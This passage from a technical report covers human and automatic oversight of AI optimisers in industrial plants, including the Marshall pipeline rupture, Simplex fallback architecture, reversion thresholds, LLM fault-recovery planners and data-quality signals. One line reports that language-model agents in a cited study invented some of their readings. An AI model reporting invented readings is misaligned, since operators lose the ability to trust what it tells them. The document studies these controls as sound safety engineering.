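Automatic control can also hide a fault. If one of the invented plant's chillers slowly loses capacity, the regulatory loops run the others harder, and the water stays at its setpoint until they have no spare capacity. An operator who looks only at the temperature sees no sign of the fault. Showing how hard the chillers are working, and making that a condition for an alert, would help.

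In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how automation affects understanding. People did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, and had different degrees of control over it. After the system failed, low awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions. The degree of control people had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was the shift from actively working through information to passively receiving it.

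Later experiments support this. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people controlling a simulated process benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, as long as it worked. When the automation failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Handing the actions to the computer is close to the step from advisory to closed-loop mode. In a simulated air traffic control study by Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), participants who had worked with less automation were faster to resolve a conflict between aircraft when the automation failed to do so.

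These were laboratory tasks, and none used trained operators at a working plant, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. In the invented plant, though, even a 2-minute delay would use half the available time.

### The Marshall pipeline rupture

In July 2010 an oil pipeline run by the Canadian company Enbridge broke near Marshall, Michigan. For more than 17 hours, the operators controlling the line from Edmonton, Alberta, attributed the alarms to causes other than a break. No optimiser was involved, so the case is evidence only about the alarms and how people responded to them. The most detailed account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

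The pipe broke at 5:58 p.m. on 25 July, during a planned shutdown. Within five minutes, software that compares the oil entering the line with the oil leaving it raised a severe leak alarm. An analyst responsible for interpreting such alarms attributed it to *column separation*, a vapour bubble that can form at low pressure and produces similar readings. The alarm then cleared by itself, as these alarms do once the oil stops flowing. A shift lead who came on duty that evening told investigators that nobody had mentioned the alarm.

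Staff restarted the pumps at 4:04 the next morning. More leak alarms followed, and a second analyst gave the same explanation. Company procedure required a shutdown if the separation had not cleared within 10 minutes, but staff were working from a draft procedure that allowed more time, and they ran the line for an hour. By then the operator was pumping oil at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but only about 71,000 gallons had arrived at the far end since the restart. The operator remarked that the line had either drained during the shutdown or was leaking. At 7:20 staff started the pumps again and ran them for another half hour.

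At 10:16 a shift lead asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk the pipeline. The manager didn't think so, partly because nobody had phoned to report a smell. Residents had been phoning the local emergency number since the previous evening, but the calls had not reached Enbridge. At 11:17 a gas-company worker rang the control room to report oil in a creek, and staff began closing the valves within minutes. About 843,000 gallons had escaped, 81% of it because of the two restarts.

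Detection worked at Marshall and there was plenty of time, but the staff misunderstood the situation. They were not swamped with leak alarms, since in 2010 the analysts averaged between 1.6 and 4.2 calls about them per 12-hour shift, much like the 3 alerts per shift in the invented plant. But the staff strongly expected the cause to be harmless. One analyst told investigators that column separation explained three out of five calls in a typical shift. In Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, Kuprewicz, a pipeline safety expert, put the share of false leak alarms at 99 in 100.

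That expectation was wrong for this alarm, though reasonable for leak alarms in general. Column separation usually occurs where a pipeline changes height, and the ground near Marshall is nearly flat. In the previous year, staff had attributed only three alarms on this line to column separation, none of them near Marshall. The operators could have checked both facts from the control room but accepted the explanation without doing so.

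The NTSB blamed inadequate training and poor teamwork more than the individuals. Enbridge had trained its control-room staff separately, and operators, shift leads and a supervisor all deferred to an analyst whose job was only to judge whether an alarm was valid. The 10-minute rule dated from a 1991 spill, when staff in the same control room had also attributed the alarms to column separation and instrument error and pumped for more than an hour. One operator said staff had become used to exceeding the 10-minute limit.

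### Running the plant by hand

Even an operator who understands the situation may no longer have the skill to deal with it. Bainbridge writes that experienced operators move a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while inexperienced ones overshoot and make it oscillate. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. Operators also tend to have to take over when something unusual is wrong, which takes more skill than normal running.

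Bainbridge worried in 1983 that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that later generations would not have them. At Yokkaichi, an operator hired since the optimiser took over may never have balanced the column by hand through a snowfall. CISA and its partners list the loss of manual skills among the risks of relying on AI in plants.

A supervisor's skill affects whether intervening helps. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) asked novice, intermediate and experienced people to supervise an autonomous robot exploring an area, then simulated the results of their interventions. Experienced supervisors achieved the greatest coverage overall. Novices did not do significantly better than the robot alone, and some made things worse. In one of the four scenarios, which suited the robot's programming,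 the robot did better without any human intervention. The evidence for an overall effect of expertise was not strong (p = 0.036), and the study did not test industrial control, but the results suggest that a person with a stop button should not automatically be counted as protection.

### Helping operators to step in

Companies can strengthen the arrangement in several ways, and the evidence for them is uneven.

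In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used a simulated formaldehyde plant to test whether explanations attached to alerts help operators. The 92 participants were mostly chemical engineering students. One group had an AI assistant that detected faults early, described their likely consequences and listed recovery steps suited to the situation. In two simpler faults, this group reacted and recovered faster than a group with the same screens but no assistant. In the hardest fault, when the reactor was at risk of overheating and many alarms went off, the only significant difference was that the assisted group acknowledged more alarms.

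In another pair of groups, alarm prioritisation lowered the error rate during the flood (p = 0.034). This is weak evidence, because Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between those two groups, and one or two would reach that level by chance.

The staff at Marshall also had an explanation from a specialist, and it misled them. An alert would be safer if it showed the readings that would count against its suggested cause, such as a flat elevation profile next to the words "column separation". Those readings should come from the DCS, not the optimiser, because Joo and Kim's agents invented some of theirs.

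Bainbridge suggests that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. In the invented plant, running without the optimiser for an hour a day would cost about 4% of the savings. The experiments on automation support the idea only indirectly, because they compared people who had kept more or less control and did not test whether an hour of practice a day preserves skill. At their old pace, Yokkaichi's operators would get only four rounds of valve adjustments in that hour, perhaps on a day when nothing difficult happened.

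Simulators can give operators some practice with difficult conditions. According to Bainbridge, a simple simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but training fast reactions requires a realistic one, and no simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of. Enbridge's simulators did not include the leak-detection alarms, so operators practised recognising leaks from pressure readings alone.

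*Sampled review of uneventful periods.* Someone should also review periods without alerts, because alerts cannot show what the detector missed. Random checks are a poor way to find rare mistakes. The invented plant's five missed cases a year are among more than 100,000 decisions that raised no alert, so an engineer who checked 20 random decisions a day would find one about every three years. Reviews are much better at finding persistent faults. For example, the optimiser's 45-minute swing described earlier would be visible in almost any hour of records.

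The Marshall rupture gives some support for reviewing earlier records. The next morning, an operator who had just come on duty went through the earlier shifts' records, saw the sudden pressure drop and told the shift lead. A supervisor still gave permission for a third start, shortly before the gas-company worker called.

If an alert goes unanswered for, say, 2 minutes, the system can hand control to the fallback controller. The simulated car in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* did something similar, warning the driver for 30 seconds and then coming to a standstill. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap.

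The figures from Marshall suggest how much an automatic stop can help. The two restarts together lasted about 91 minutes and pumped about 683,000 gallons into the broken pipe. If the pumps had stopped automatically after 10 minutes each time, and the flow had been steady, about 150,000 gallons would have gone in. Enbridge's staff could not have decided to exceed the limit, although they might have restarted the pumps more often. An automatic stop would also have hindered refilling a line that really had drained, which was the purpose of the draft procedure.

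The more false alerts there are, the more time automatic reversion can take from the optimiser. If operators answered none of the hypothetical plant's 6 alerts a day, and each unanswered alert returned the plant to its old rules for an hour, it would run without the optimiser a quarter of the time. If they answered nine out of ten, that would fall to about 2.5%. The response also has to fit the fault. Returning the setpoint to 7 °C does not help if the chillers have stopped, so in that case the automatic response should be to restart them.

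## Reversion to another controller

Strictly, reversion is a change of controller. It does not by itself restore the earlier setpoints, let alone the plant's earlier condition. When people say that a plant "went back" after trouble with its optimiser, they may mean any of these three things.

If an operator switches off the invented plant's optimiser while the water is at 8.5 °C, the fallback controller takes over immediately. If its rules keep the last setpoint, the chillers keep the water at 8.5 °C, and operators still have only 9 minutes to respond if the chillers fail. If its rules change the setpoint to 7 °C, the change takes effect at once, but operators don't have 24 minutes again until the water has cooled.

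Someone also has to decide which earlier setpoint to restore. The most recent one may be part of the problem, as with Rosenthal's gate, which went back to the last accepted target after that target had drifted along with the column. Engineers can avoid this by fixing the value in advance, for example at 7 °C.

Sometimes nobody can restore the earlier condition. If a distillation column has been sending impure product to a tank, correcting the targets improves only what the column makes from then on, and the company has to blend, reprocess or discount what is already in the tank. Closing the feed to a reactor that gives off heat doesn't stop the material already inside from reacting. Vyas and Mercangöz found a similar effect in their simulated chemical plant. After a vent valve lost most of its capacity, a language model repeatedly cut throughput and changed the pressure setpoint. The simulation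 removed the fault after about 188 minutes, but the plant still stopped some 50 minutes later because a drum at the top of the column had run too low on liquid.

### Where control can go

| Destination | In the invented plant | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier rules | The old program chooses the setpoint and the number of chillers | Rules that still suit the equipment | Nobody may have checked them for years |
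| An operator | A person chooses the setpoint | Someone who is free, informed and in practice | Slow to start |
| Neutral state | The setpoint stays at 7 °C whatever the weather | One setting that is safe in all conditions | Wastes energy and cannot adapt |
| Shutdown | A breaker cuts power to the equipment | A safe way to stop | Ends production |

Whether to revert to another controller or shut down depends first on whether the plant is safe when it stops. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, reserve a special safety controller for systems that are not "fail-safe", meaning that a failure in them can cause damage. An aeroplane is not fail-safe, and neither are the invented plant's chillers, because the water warms when they stop. The chillers therefore need a controller to fall back on. Cutting power to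 the equipment that the water cools ends the danger as well as production, so shutdown is a sensible last resort there.

A human operator is a less reliable fallback than it may seem. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, counts human operators, along with very complex software, among the components whose correctness nobody can verify. One example is a hospital patient who can press a button for more morphine, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. By the same reasoning, it is usually better to return the invented plant to its old rules and call the operator at the same time, so that the operator can take over a plant that the rules are already controlling.

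### The Simplex architecture

Sha and colleagues developed the best-known design for reverting to another controller in time, the *Simplex architecture*, at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. They wanted factories to be able to try new control software without stopping production. They describe a research department that improved a product's yield and quality in a pilot plant with new setpoints and a small change to the processing sequence. The line manager refused to install the changes because the technician who wrote the control programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had brought the whole process down.

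Their 1995 report divides the states of a plant into operational, hazardous and mishap states. Mishap states involve damage or injury, and hazardous states lie between these and the operational states. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state. If the invented plant operates at up to 8.5 °C and the equipment overheats above 10 °C, its margin is 1.5 °C.

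Sha gave the idea its usual form in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. As Crenshaw (2008) summarises it, the aim is to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The architecture has three parts:

1. a simple controller that engineers understand well enough to trust;
2. a complex controller that performs better but that nobody can fully verify, such as a learned optimiser;
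3. a decision rule that leaves the complex controller in charge only while the simple one could still recover the plant.

The rule accepts a command from the complex controller only if the simple controller could still recover the system from the resulting state. It does not judge whether the command is a good one. Sha explains why by contrasting control with sorting a list. A short check can confirm that an unverified program has put the list in order, and a slow but trusted program can redo the work if it has not. Control commands rarely allow such a check, because nobody may know the correct command.

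Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller used the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

For such a design, Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed. In the invented plant, the old rules should therefore run on the DCS, not on the optimiser's server, and should keep running while the optimiser is in control.

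Simplex protects only against leaving the recoverable region. Rosenthal's language model spoiled a product while the column stayed well within its limits, and a rule that checked only those limits would have left the model in control. Sha and colleagues separate performance requirements from safety requirements for this reason, and a plant needs a separate trigger for poor performance. They also suggest comparing the two controllers' outputs. When a plant is far from its setpoint, any reasonable controller pushes hard to bring it back, so the outputs should agree closely. A disagreement between the optimiser and the old rules may be harmless when the plant is near its setpoint, but it is a good reason to revert when the water is already too warm.

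### When the invented plant must revert

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) derives a numerical threshold for the decision rule in two steps. It first finds the set of recoverable states, from which the simple controller can always keep the plant safe. It then shrinks that set by the most the plant's state can change before the next check.

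With the invented plant's chillers off, the recoverable states end at 9.4 °C, which leaves 0.6 °C for the 6-minute restart. The optimiser makes a decision every 5 minutes, and if the rule checks the temperature equally often, the water can warm by another 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 °C before the next chance to revert. Control must therefore revert at

10 − 0.1 × (5 + 6) = 8.9 °C

If a check finds the water at 8.8 °C, the optimiser can stay in control. In the worst case, the water reaches 9.3 °C by the next check, the fallback controller restarts the chillers, and the water peaks at 9.9 °C. If the rule let the optimiser continue at 9 °C, the peak could be 10.1 °C.

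| Change in the assumptions | Calculation | Control must revert at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 − 0.1 × (5 + 6) | 8.9 °C |
| The rule checks every minute | 10 − 0.1 × (1 + 6) | 9.3 °C |
| The thermometer may read 0.3 °C low | 10 − 0.3 − 0.1 × (5 + 6) | 8.6 °C |
| An operator may need 10 minutes to order the restart | 10 − 0.1 × (5 + 10 + 6) | 7.9 °C |
| Heat load is low, so the water warms half as fast | 10 − 0.05 × (5 + 6) | 9.45 °C |

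The fourth row shows why it matters which controller takes over. If only a person can restart the chillers, control has to revert below the optimiser's upper limit of 8.5 °C, so the plant would revert during normal operation. An automatic restart removes that conflict. Checking the temperature more often than the optimiser makes decisions is also an easy improvement, because reading a thermometer takes almost no time.

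The last row concerns unnecessary reversion, such as taking control from the optimiser at 8.9 °C when 9.45 °C would be soon enough. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a path-following wheeled robot. The method calculates the recoverable regions for many conditions in advance, and while the robot moves, a decision module assembles the region that fits the current ones. The module can also choose among several trusted controllers. It kept the robot safe under injected faults and shielded a controller trained to imitate examples. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. The tests used two kinds of simulation and a physical robot, whose motion is much easier to model than a refinery's behaviour.

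Jäger and colleagues do not mix the two controllers' commands as the plant nears a limit because, although mixing avoids a sudden change, it can produce a command that suits neither control strategy. If the optimiser would run only chiller A and the old rules only chiller B, an equal mixture runs both at half load. At BCOOLER's sites, this used more electricity than running one chiller when demand was low.

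### Taking over without a jump

Switching controllers can itself disturb the plant. In *bumpless transfer*, the new controller's first signal to the equipment equals the old controller's last one. If the new controller has an integral term, engineers achieve this by choosing that term's starting value.

Take the reactor with the cooling jacket, and suppose an optimiser has been moving its valve directly, as at Yokkaichi. The fallback is a PID controller without the derivative term:

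u = b + K × e + I

Here u is the valve opening, b is its usual opening of 40%, K is 5 percentage points per degree, e is the number of degrees too hot, and I is the integral term. When the fallback takes over, the valve is 60% open and the reactor is 1 °C too hot. If I started at zero, the first signal would be 40 + 5 = 45%. The valve would close by 15 points while the reactor was already too hot. Vyas and Mercangöz use the standard remedy in their simulated plant's control loops, which is to solve the equation for I at the moment of change:

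I = u − b − K × e = 60 − 40 − 5 = 15

The first signal is then 40 + 5 + 15 = 60%, so the valve does not move. The controller works normally from there. With Ti at 4 minutes, the integral term adds 1.25 points a minute while the error stays at 1 °C, so the valve is 61.25% open after one minute.

Leaving the fallback controller to calculate in the background does not solve the problem and can make it worse. Suppose the optimiser deliberately runs the reactor 1 °C above the fallback's setpoint for 2 hours. The idle controller's integral term grows by 1.25 points a minute, or 150 points in total, and at takeover the valve would jump fully open. Engineers call this growth *windup* and prevent it by tracking, which means continually resetting the integral term so that the idle controller's output matches the signal going to the valve.

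Sha and colleagues use a different method when one piece of software replaces another. The new unit calculates its output from live data, but the system does not use that output until the unit has settled. This works for a planned upgrade but not for an emergency, when there is no time to wait.

Bumpless transfer removes the jump in the signal to the equipment, but the setpoint may still have to change. If the invented plant's fallback wrote 7 °C in place of 8.5 °C, the chillers' regulatory loops would have a sudden error of 1.5 °C and raise power sharply. On a quiet night, the fallback can start from 8.5 °C and lower the setpoint gradually over 15 minutes. If control reverted because the water was too warm, a gradual change would delay the cooling the plant needs, so a jump is better.

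### Going back to the optimiser

Suppose a fault made the optimiser keep switching the chillers off, and control returned to it as soon as the water was below 8.9 °C. The fallback would restart the chillers, the water would cool to 8.8 °C, the optimiser would resume and switch them off again, and the cycle would repeat. If each cycle took 20 minutes, the chillers would start three times an hour, six times as often as BCOOLER's limit of one on-off cycle every 2 hours. Measurement noise can cause a similar problem in a plant with no fault by pushing the reading repeatedly across the limit. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026) notes that noisy measurements can make switched controllers chatter, or even behave chaotically, for certain tuning values.

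One remedy is a larger margin for returning than for leaving. Mehmood and colleagues hand control back only when the plant could not leave the safe region within several time steps, even in the worst case. With three steps of 5 minutes, the invented plant's optimiser could resume when the water was below

9.4 − 3 × 0.5 = 7.9 °C

and would then keep control for at least 15 minutes. The gap between 7.9 and 8.9 °C absorbs the noise.

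Another remedy is a minimum time under the trusted controller, known as *dwell time*. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that switching too quickly between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each is stable alone. *Advanced PID architectures* adds that good protection against windup usually makes such restrictions unnecessary. That applies to PID controllers that take turns controlling a valve as conditions change, and is less reassuring when one controller may be faulty.

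If the optimiser is at fault, a margin or a waiting time slows the cycle but doesn't end it. With an hour's wait, the faulty optimiser above could still stop the chillers more than 20 times a day. Someone therefore has to find out why control reverted. The protective interlocks in Vyas and Mercangöz's plant combine a margin with a reset request. One acts when the reactor pressure reaches 4 bar and stays active until the pressure is below 3.8 bar and someone requests a reset.

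Automatic return to a learned controller is reasonable when the cause of the fallback is known and harmless. At a factory in Darmstadt, a learned controller resumed automatically after each fallback. A good compromise for the invented plant would be to allow one automatic return a day and require an engineer's approval for any others that day.

### Google's design and BCOOLER's

In 2018 Gamble and Gao listed eight safety mechanisms for the system that cools Google's data centres, several of which concern reversion. The control system monitors continuously for violations of the safety constraints and, if one occurs, moves automatically to a "neutral state", with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes. Operators can leave AI control at any time, after which the site's own rules control the plant, and a human command always takes precedence.

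This covers most of what a design needs, but Gamble and Gao do not define the neutral state, which may be the site's rules. They also do not say how often control reverted, or who or what decides to return control to the AI.

Luo and colleagues are more specific about BCOOLER. The old rules control the building by default, and BCOOLER's setpoints take effect only after an operator of the building's control system flips a switch. Control goes back to the old rules in any of these cases:

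- BCOOLER breaks a constraint by more than the tolerable amount.
- BCOOLER produces no action, because of a software fault or because its constraints conflict.
- Somebody at DeepMind or Trane is uncomfortable with its choices and disables it.

Trane then had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume. This rules out rapid switching, but the plant forgoes savings while it waits for a person. Each reversion also has to be explained before anyone reverses it, which gives the team useful information. The team identified some faults in the data only when it noticed that BCOOLER was no longer in control.

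Neither design depends on the AI to recognise its own failure. With BCOOLER, control also reverts when data are missing or the software crashes. A plant can handle both cases if it can detect when its optimiser stops sending signals.

### Language models that plan a recovery

A fixed fallback responds in the same way to every fault. If a pump fails, the old rule-based controller may keep directing liquid through it until the plant stops. Several research groups have therefore tried using language models to choose a recovery for each fault.

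Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, divide fault handling into steps. Conventional software detects and identifies the fault. A language model picks a safe target state, and a second call turns that into commands or new setpoints, using a database of the plant's equipment, limits and procedures. A simulator tests the proposal, and fixed rules accept or reject it. After a rejection, the model receives the reason and tries again. If it finds no acceptable plan within the time allowed, control passes to the plant's safety system.

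The tests used two simulated plants and two of OpenAI's smaller models, with ten runs for each fault. The mixing plant empties three tanks into a fourth through a main pump or a bypass. In the stirred-tank reactor, PID loops control temperature, level and inflow, and the language model may change only their setpoints.

| Simulated plant | Fault | Successful runs, GPT-4.1 mini | Successful runs, GPT-4o mini |
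|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Pump failure, clogged line or leak | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Mixing | Degraded pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing | Faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Reactor | Fouled cooling surface | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor | Degraded pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor | Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

For the mixing plant, Vyas and colleagues report totals of 60 and 51 out of 60. The five faults account for only 50 runs per model, so the totals seem to include ten runs without a fault. For the reactor, the totals are 28 and 23 out of 30.

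In the mixing plant, GPT-4o mini never left out a pump or valve that it needed, but with the degraded pump it often switched that pump on as well. With the faulty sensor, it chose the bypass although the main route still worked. Retrying helped when the first mistake was a slip, but a model that has misunderstood the fault tends to repeat the same mistake in different forms. With the stuck cooling valve, GPT-4.1 mini typically needed about two retries and succeeded in every run, while none of the GPT-4o mini runs that needed a second attempt succeeded.

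When the model used up its five retries in the reactor, a fixed fallback took over. Vyas and colleagues counted those runs as failures even though the plant may have kept running. The success rates therefore measure the planner's performance, and a plant with a good fallback could be more reliable than they suggest.

Vyas and Mercangöz's 20 scenarios are harder, with up to three faults at once, and 18 of them ended in a plant stop without intervention. Three of their four language models reduced this to between 5 and 8 stops when their proposals were checked. Those three each had 7 stops without checks when they decided only once per fault unless a new alarm came, so most of the improvement came from the planning. Checks mattered more when a model could decide again every 5 minutes. In that setup, GPT-5 nano had 9 stops without a check and 5 with the better checks. Each combination ran only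 once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops means little.

With most of the checks, if all four of the model's proposals fail, no new action goes to the plant, and the regulatory loops and interlocks continue to run. Doing nothing nearly always ended in a plant stop, so an interlock usually stops the plant in these cases. With a check that simulates the plant, the system can instead carry out the best rejected proposal if it improves on doing nothing. That proposal may gain time even if it does not fix the fault.

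A bad recovery plan can also be worse than none. In one scenario, a drum began to leak 10 minutes into the run. The unchecked model lowered the drum's level setpoint, which drew off more liquid, and the plant stopped after about 23 minutes instead of 46.

Vyas and Mercangöz compared the language models against no intervention but not against fixed recovery rules, which is the comparison that matters most for reversion. Four of the 20 scenarios are single pump failures with a working spare, and a rule that starts the spare pump would probably handle them. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) accept that a language model is the wrong tool when rules already cover the problem, the possible faults are few, or the plant needs a response within milliseconds.

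The planners should therefore be most useful for faults that nobody foresaw. But the check is also weakest for these faults, because a simulator can test a plan only against faults that somebody has modelled. Each planner also had other advantages in the studies. In the mixing plant and the reactor, it was told which fault had occurred. In the 20-scenario benchmark, the simulated plant was paused while the planner decided, which took between 8 seconds and almost 7 minutes on average. The models were small and cheap, so stronger ones may plan better, but they would also need time.

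If a planner in the invented plant had 5 minutes to find a recovery before the fallback took over, the switching point would fall from 8.9 to 8.4 °C, just below the optimiser's upper limit. It seems better for the fallback controller to restart the chillers at once and for the language model to then propose improvements while the plant is safe.

### Testing reversion

Like a trip, a fallback controller that runs only in emergencies can break without anyone noticing. If it uses fixed rules, they can also become less suitable when the equipment changes.

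*Fault injection.* In a simulator, engineers can make the optimiser stop responding, send impossible values, repeat its last command or drift slowly, and then check that control reverts in time. The most important tests combine faults, such as an optimiser failure while a chiller is out of service. Sha and colleagues demonstrated Simplex with a computer that balanced a rod on its end, and invited the audience to insert any errors they liked into the running control software. Outsiders are good at devising such errors because they do not share the designers' assumptions. For language models, Vyas and colleagues recommend replaying recorded fault scenarios at every model update and accepting the new version only if its plans pass the same checks. Their two simulated plants are publicly available for this purpose.

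A simulator cannot show that the real switchover works or that the old rules still suit the real chillers. BCOOLER's live trials incidentally tested both. For three months at each of two sites, control alternated daily between BCOOLER and the old rules, so each site returned to the old rules about 45 times. Luo and colleagues excluded the 2 hours after each switchover from their comparison so that one controller's effects would not be attributed to the other. They do not report how smoothly the switchovers went.

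Frequent switchovers find hidden faults early. Suppose the invented plant's fallback develops a hidden fault once every two years on average, perhaps because someone renames a sensor. If staff switch to it once a year, the fallback is broken more than 20% of the time. With monthly switchovers this falls to about 2%, and with daily ones to less than 0.1%.

*Current tuning.* Chillers lose capacity as deposits build up and regain it when staff clean them, and thermometer readings shift when someone recalibrates the sensors. If a company adds a second chiller that responds to the same signal, each point of that signal may produce twice as much cooling, and a loop that was stable can begin to oscillate. The optimiser may adapt by learning from new data, while the old rules keep their old settings. Before BCOOLER's trials, engineers tuned the old rules, which improved the fallback and made the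 comparison fairer. Staff should retest the fallback after every equipment change, and a named person should be responsible for it, because a controller that rarely runs is easy to forget.

*Rehearsal by operators.* Operators lose manual skill when they do not use it, and they need to practise the handover too. In the invented plant, they would practise finding the switch, confirming on the DCS screen that the optimiser no longer writes setpoints, and checking which setpoint is in force. A drill should start at 8.5 °C with the chillers stopped, because operators who have practised only at 7 °C are used to having 24 minutes and would have less time at 8.5 °C.

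Suppose the invented plant has made 60 switchovers without a failure. If each fails independently with probability p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of it is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

so at 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be about 5%. A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials.

| Switchovers without a failure | Failure rate could still be | Time needed at one a week | Time needed at one a day |
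|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 14 months | 2 months |
| 300 | 1% | Almost 6 years | 10 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 58 years | 8 years |

One failure in 60 would raise the upper limit to nearly 8%. GPT-4.1 mini's perfect score in the mixing plant, 50 successes with faults, is likewise compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%. Those runs covered only five faults, ten times each, so they are even weaker evidence about how it would handle a sixth fault.

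If the hypothetical plant needed its fallback four times a year and the fallback failed 5% of the time, reversion would fail about once every five years, leaving the operators or the trip to protect the equipment. Switching to the fallback for an hour a day would make staff more certain that it works, and would give up only about 4% of the optimiser's savings.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble unplanned reversions. Staff schedule planned switchovers for quiet periods, when the water is cool and the chillers work, whereas unplanned reversions happen when something is already wrong. A plant should therefore count planned and unplanned reversions separately. A major change to the chillers or to the fallback's rules also weakens the evidence from earlier successes, and a cautious engineer would start the count again.

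## Missing, stale and wrong data

The rule that takes control from the invented plant's optimiser at 8.9 °C works only if the thermometer reading is recent and correct. Plant data can go wrong in several ways, and the usual warning signals detect only some of them.

### Six kinds of fault

Three signals help detect bad data. A timestamp gives the time of a reading, a quality flag marks a reading as good or doubtful, and a heartbeat keeps changing as long as a program is running.

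| Fault | Example in the invented plant | Timestamp detects it | Quality flag detects it | Heartbeat detects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No value | The thermometer's cable breaks | Yes | Usually | Only if the whole link fails |
| Old value | Readings arrive 10 minutes late | Yes, if the clocks agree | Not reliably | Only if the whole link fails |
| Frozen value | The thermometer sends 7.0 °C whatever the water does | Rarely | Only if the device detects it | No |
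| Drift | The thermometer reads 1 °C low after two years | No | Only if the device detects it | No |
| Wrong unit or scale | The readings are in °C but the limit is in °F | No | Rarely | No |
| Command not carried out | The optimiser sends 7 °C but the chillers stay at 8.5 °C | No | No | Only if the whole link fails |

A *stale value* is a measurement that is too old for the decision it is used for, so a ten-minute-old reading can be stale for one decision and good enough for another.

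A unit error can disable a limit without any visible sign. The invented plant's limit of 10 °C is 50 °F. If an engineer enters the limit as 50 and the thermometer reports in Celsius, the check passes until the water reaches 50 °C. With the opposite mistake, a reading of 45 °F against a limit of 10, the check fails immediately and somebody fixes it the same day, so the unit errors that remain tend to be the dangerous ones.

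Commands can also fail to take effect as sent. At BCOOLER's sites, the building's control system ran its own safety checks and could change an action before passing it to the equipment, according to Luo and colleagues. An optimiser that records the commands it sent, rather than those that took effect, learns from wrong data. The gate can also misjudge the size of a change. If it takes the setpoint to be 8 °C while the chillers are still at 7 °C, it will pass a command of 8.5 °C as a change of half a degree when the real change is 1.5 °C. The optimiser and the gate should both read the current setpoint back from the DCS. This confirms only that the DCS accepted the number, so a person or an automated check also has to confirm that the water temperature responds.

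### Timestamps, flags and heartbeats

Many plants pass measurements between programs using the OPC UA standard, and the current edition of its part on plant measurements is OPC Foundation's *OPC Unified Architecture* (2026). Each value can carry a status and two timestamps. According to OPC Foundation's *DataValue*, the source timestamp should give the time when the value or its status last changed, and the server timestamp gives the time when the server received the value or when the value was last known to be accurate. If a device checks a steady temperature every half-second and last sent a change 3 minutes ago, the source timestamp is 3 minutes old but the server timestamp is at most half a second old. An optimiser that judged staleness only by the source timestamp would discard a good reading.

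When the connection to a thermometer fails, the server may keep supplying the last good value, marked "uncertain", with a server timestamp that gives the time of the last check on the connection. An hour-old temperature can therefore carry a timestamp from a few seconds ago. OPC Foundation's *Data Access status codes* notes that the time when the value was last known to be true is no longer available. An optimiser has to check the status as well as the timestamp, and should keep its own record of when it last received a good value.

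The status is good, uncertain or bad, and more specific codes cover cases such as a failed sensor or a suspected calibration fault. The standard requires programs to check at least the broad grade before they use a value. It has no code for stale values, so the receiving program has to detect them from the timestamps. A value graded "good" may still be unreliable, because a server that does not support status information has to return "good" for everything. If a technician disconnects the thermometer and types in 7 °C by hand, that value is also graded "good". A more specific code marks it as a local override, but a program that checks only the broad grade will miss this.

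Heartbeats have a narrower use. ABB, an automation company, writes that external predictive controllers often send a heartbeat to show the rest of the plant that they are running. If the signal stops, the DCS can revert to the fallback. This catches a crashed optimiser, but one working from wrong temperatures still sends a regular heartbeat. The signal should come from the part of the program that calculates the setpoints, because a separate part could keep sending it after the calculation had hung. An OPC UA server sends a similar signal, called a keep-alive message, when it has had nothing new to report for a while. The OPC Foundation specifies that these messages continue even after a program has switched off the delivery of data, so their arrival does not show that measurements are getting through.

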